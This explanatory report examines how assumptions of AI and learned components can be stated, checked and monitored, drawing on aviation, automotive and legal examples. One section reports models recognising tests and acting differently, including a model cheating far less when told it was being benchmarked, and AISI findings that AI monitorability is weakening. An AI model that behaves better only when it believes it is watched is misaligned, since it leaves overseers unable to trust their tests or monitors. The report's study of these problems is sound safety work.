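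The sepsis model lies between the two. Its designers can list its inputs, such as age, laboratory values and vital signs, and set a range for each. But patient populations can differ in ways that the ranges for individual inputs don't capture. Michigan's patients might all fall within those ranges, and the model could still rank them poorly.

Some assumptions about language models are nevertheless easy to write down. "This agent has no internet access" can be stated as briefly as Ariane's 16-bit limit, and it is much easier to check than a claim about the model's judgement. The comparison with Ariane therefore fits the system around a model better than it fits the model itself.

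The other important difference is that an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case the results do not show how it will behave in real use. Its contract then contains a hidden assumption, that the model identifies its situation as a test, and repeating the test does not remove it. The SRI, by contrast, could not distinguish a test bench from a rocket, so a realistic test would have exposed its fault.

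Some evidence suggests that this already happens. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2. Researchers examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests, and in 43% of the transcripts they linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema points out that these percentages do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

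peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect in one environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

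If tests before release become less trustworthy, developers have to depend more on monitoring models in use, which is also becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

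A model can also mistake real use for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning shows that it correctly concluded nobody was at risk, because it may reach the same conclusion when the people are real.

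## How can an AI component's assumptions be stated, checked and monitored?

It is hard to write down which photographs of a runway a neural network will interpret correctly. Developers use learned components largely because nobody can fully specify such tasks, so a learned component's contract has to rely partly on measurement.

### Describing where a component works

Car makers use the term "operational design domain" for the range of conditions in which an automated system should work, and European aviation regulators have adopted the idea for machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between about 150 m and 5.6 km from the runway, within 4 degrees of the approach path on either side, and banked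 by no more than 10 degrees. The runway must have its usual markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

Only 64% of the images in a public set of 12,212 training images fell within the limits on position and attitude, and the rest were discarded before training. The data set does not record weather or lighting, so those conditions could not be checked, either in the training images or later during operation.

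AI developers often publish a model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It lists a model's intended uses, the uses outside its scope and its test results, ideally broken down by group or condition. A card is a good place to record assumptions, but if it gives an average accuracy without the test conditions, readers can't judge whether the figure applies to their own use.

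The car-safety standard ISO 26262 has a procedure for a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops before knowing which car will use it. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car and develops the part accordingly. The company that builds the part into a car must then confirm each assumption and, if one is false, change the car or have the part changed. This keeps each company from assuming that the other has checked.

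### A contract for a detector

Suppose a car's detector misses pedestrians in 1% of camera frames. One miss is harmless because the next frame arrives in time to brake, but two in a row cause harm. The chance of missing a pedestrian in two consecutive frames is *m* × *c*, where *m* is the chance of a miss in the first frame and *c* is the chance of a miss in the second after a miss in the first.

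| Setting | *m* | *c* | Both frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site, independent misses | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| New site, independent misses | 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| New site, misses always come together | 10% | 100% | 1 in 10 |

Between the first row and the last, the miss rate rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%, and the risk rises a thousandfold. Misses can occur together because low sun or a dirty lens affects neighbouring frames alike, much as one trajectory stopped both of Ariane's SRIs. A test report that gave only the miss rate would not show the change in *c*.

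This contract would have flagged both:

| Part of the contract | Content | At the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Camera position, lighting and weather match the supplier's tests, and the weights are unchanged | The car maker must check |
| Guarantee 1 | The detector misses at most 1% of frames that contain a pedestrian | Fails at 10% |
| Guarantee 2 | After a miss, it misses the next frame at most 1% of the time | Fails at 100% |
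| Condition of reuse | The car maker measures both rates at each new site, and again after any change to the camera or weights | Reveals both failures before use |

The braking system relies on both guarantees. The second is easy to leave out because anyone who multiplies 1% by 1% assumes it without stating it.

Finding a large violation takes little data. In 100 frames with pedestrians, the detector would miss about 10 at the new site instead of about 1, and testers could see from the first few misses that they cluster. Showing that the detector meets the contract takes much more data. To be 95% confident that *c* is at most 1%, testers would need about 300 misses, none of them followed by another, which would take about 30,000 frames at a 1% miss rate.

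The contract is also stricter than necessary. The braking system needs only *m* × *c* to be at most 1 in 10,000, so a detector with an *m* of 0.5% and a *c* of 2% would be just as safe.

### Deriving the assumption for TaxiNet

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate the least that a system needs from a neural network, without analysing the network itself. Their example is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

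The controller and the aircraft's movement are simple enough to analyse completely. The camera and the network are not, because nobody can model every image the camera might take. The method therefore allows the network to report anything and works out which reports would be dangerous:

1. The researchers divide distance into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right. That gives nine possible positions and nine possible estimates.
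2. They check that the controller is safe when every estimate is correct. If it is not, the controller needs fixing first.
3. They let the estimates take any value and find every sequence of events in which the aircraft breaks one of the two limits.
4. They trace each of these errors back to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
5. They merge situations that look the same from the available signals. If any of the merged situations leads to an error, they treat the whole group as an error.
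6. They place no restriction on sequences that cannot occur, and remove those that lead to an error. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

When the assumption covers both true positions and estimates, it is the weakest one that guarantees the modelled aircraft stays safe. Any camera and network that violate it can cause an error. The table gives three of the positions in the published model.

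| True position | Safe commands | Safe estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | Any | 9 |
| Right of centre, pointing straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right of centre, pointing right | Left | 3 |

In the last row, the network may wrongly estimate that the aircraft is near the centre line, as long as its output shows the aircraft pointing right, because the controller will still turn left. Developers can train and test a network against these conditions, which are easier to meet than a requirement that the estimates be correct.

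In service, the system has no access to the aircraft's true position, so the researchers derived a second, stricter assumption that uses only the network's estimates. A runtime monitor can check the estimates against this assumption and stop the aircraft when they violate it. The monitor has seven states when there are nine possible estimates, and 301 states when there are 303. The larger monitor took about 82 seconds to calculate on a laptop.

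The researchers confirmed that the modelled aircraft never broke either limit with the monitor running. However, the monitor would often stop the aircraft. The probability of a stop approached 100% over long runs for both versions of the network they tried, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

The published error rates imply that, if errors in distance and heading are independent, an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight makes an unnecessary right turn about 29% of the time. That turn leaves it right of centre and pointing right, where about 26% of estimates violate the assumption. The monitor would therefore stop the aircraft within the first two steps about 8% of the time.

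The guarantee also depends on a model in which each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way. On a wet taxiway or in a crosswind, a real aircraft could drift from the position the model predicts, and the monitor could then accept a dangerous estimate.

### Using a supplier's guarantee

Engineers can also combine proofs with tests. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera-based neural network, then uses the median, or middle, reading. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate only if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser only if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median must be accurate however wrong the camera is, because the middle of three readings can't fall outside the range between the two accurate ones.

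Both conditions held in 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After 8 hours they had shown that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system without the suppliers' guarantees gave 91.55%.

This approach suits reuse because engineers can retest a changed component without starting again. But the researchers used simplified sensor models and assumed the guarantees held. A system that might fail in 5% of cases is also not nearly ready for use on roads.

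### Checking the assumption at a new site

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks whether an assumption about perception still holds in a new place. The researchers first record how often each kind of estimation error occurs in each situation and put a range around each rate. From these ranges they calculate the lowest level of safety the system could have. They then collect data at the new site and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the old ranges.

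In a test on a simulated agent that had to reach a waypoint, the probability was 0.65 to 0.78 in the original environment and 0 in ten altered ones. In the altered environments, the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, below the original guarantee of at least 58%.

The test is close to what the detector's contract requires. However, the researchers left out smaller changes because they could not classify them conclusively, and an engineer is most likely to overlook those changes. Their single figure is also a median across situations, so the fit could be much worse in nearly half of them.

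Other recent methods need a bound on the network's errors that nobody can prove. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a "perception contract", a simplified description of a network's errors that is broad enough to cover its real behaviour and narrow enough for a safety proof. Researchers have built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, but they can only use data to check whether the contracts match the real network. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports 100% safety in a small-scale driving test, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee also holds only if the error bound is valid.

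*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that contracts are not enough if data loses its meaning as it passes between components. For example, a detector might send "no obstacle" both when the road is clear and when it cannot read the image. A planner that treats this message as a clear road would drive on even when the image was unreadable, although both components had followed their contracts as written.

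Contracts for language-model agents are easier to write about actions than about text. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a supervisor that checks the sequence of tools an agent uses. One of its contracts assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. Checking actions avoids much of the difficulty of testing every possible request, because the agent can issue a refund in only a few ways, however the customer words the request. The contract does not cover harm from what the agent tells the customer.

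### How well do monitors work?

Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of runtime monitor and tested one of each on their runway detector. The first uses other sensors to check the operating conditions, in this case the aircraft's position and attitude. The second compares properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third looks for unusual values inside the network while it processes the image.

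The detector made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images because it was a small network and the standard for a correct answer was strict. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
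| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many good images that the accepted ones were only slightly more reliable than before. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

They also tested deliberately damaged images. With the strongest random noise, the detector failed on 82% of them. The check on image properties caught every failure, but only by rejecting every image. The check on internal values caught about 6% of the failures, probably because it relied on the same network that the noise had disturbed.

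Missed objects are particularly hard to detect. A detector gives each object it reports a confidence score, but a missed object may have no score, as *TRIM* (2026) notes. In the pedestrian example, a monitor could flag a person who disappears for two frames and then returns, but it would need another sensor, such as radar, to detect someone the camera never picked up.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports better results for a monitor in simulated driving. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that the system had not noticed, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. The false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario, or about two an hour if each scenario lasted a minute.

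### What happens after an alarm?

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a companion study of TaxiNet, adds a monitor that checks the network's internal values. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts or enters a fail-safe state. About 82% of images passed, and the network estimated the heading correctly for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images.

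The researchers' model treats repeated readings as independent, which implies that three images in a row would all fail only about 0.6% of the time. But glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next two as well, so the true figure could be as high as 18%. The pedestrian example has the same problem.

The right response to an alarm depends on the system, as it did with MCAS and Ariane's SRI. A landing aircraft can wait for a better image or abandon the approach, but a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway because of a false alarm may cause a crash. If the system hands control to a person, its designers need evidence about how people respond, as Boeing needed for MCAS.

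### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment, and a safety specification, which states the property the system must have. A verifier then produces a proof, or comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

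In contract terms, the world model is the assumption. In the TaxiNet work, the world model describes how the aircraft moves, and the specification consists of the two limits on distance and heading.

The accuracy of the world model can therefore matter more than the strength of the proof. Suppose a proof limits the risk of harm to 1 in a million if the world model is right, but the model has a 1% chance of omitting something important (both figures are invented). Without separate evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, the overall risk could be about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly reduce it.

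Testing how well a world model predicts does not solve this. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that accurate prediction alone does not make a system safe, because errors can also arise in observation, memory, planning or action, and can persist when the system updates itself. A model might also predict ordinary conditions almost perfectly but miss the rare event that causes an accident. A capable AI system could increase the risk, because when it searches for plans that look safe in the model, it may find one that looks safe only because the model is wrong.

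Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that a world model can be incomplete, provided it covers the effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates the range of what might happen. This works well for the braking controller, because a model that allows any deceleration of 5 m/s² or more covers every road with at least that much grip. It is less promising for an AI system that advises millions of people, because a model that allowed for everything they might do could rule out every useful system. Peper and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a small scale. Wider ranges for the error rates were more likely to cover the real ones, but they lowered the guaranteed level of safety.

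Another possible answer is to let the world model improve during use, as *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes. The paper cites research in which a learned model's error can be measured. That could help with gradual change. But the measurements come from past data, and each update changes the assumption, so the verifier has to redo the proof.

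Specifications can have gaps too. The two limits for TaxiNet do not cover other vehicles, so an aircraft could meet both and still hit a fuel truck on the centre line.

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for their braking example by hand, which took significant time. For a drone example of similar complexity, the AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean verified them. A proof checker cannot check whether a world model matches the real world, so that check still depends on observation.

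### Standards and law at the end of 2026

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics, but a neural network can cause an accident when nothing is broken, because its output is not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers such failures. According to ISO (2024), it applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and describes properties that engineers can use to build a safety argument. ISO says it covers the whole life cycle, including data quality, testing and ways to limit failures. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, but both listed revision projects have since been abandoned, so the timing of a new edition is unclear.

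Aviation's main standard on machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, has not yet been published. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed its joint committee in 2019. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027. A US report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

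Under the EU's AI Act, a company takes on a provider's legal duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk AI system or gives another AI system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants becomes responsible for showing that the tool meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

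Moving an unmodified system to a new hospital for the same purpose does not count as either kind of change, even if the patients there are very different. Other duties partly cover this gap. Providers must use data suited to the places where they intend the system to work. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions and monitor it, and if they control the input data, they must make sure it is representative enough for the system's purpose.

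These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. According to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The Act's 2024 text also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep moving an old model into new settings without meeting these requirements, as long as it did not change the design or purpose.
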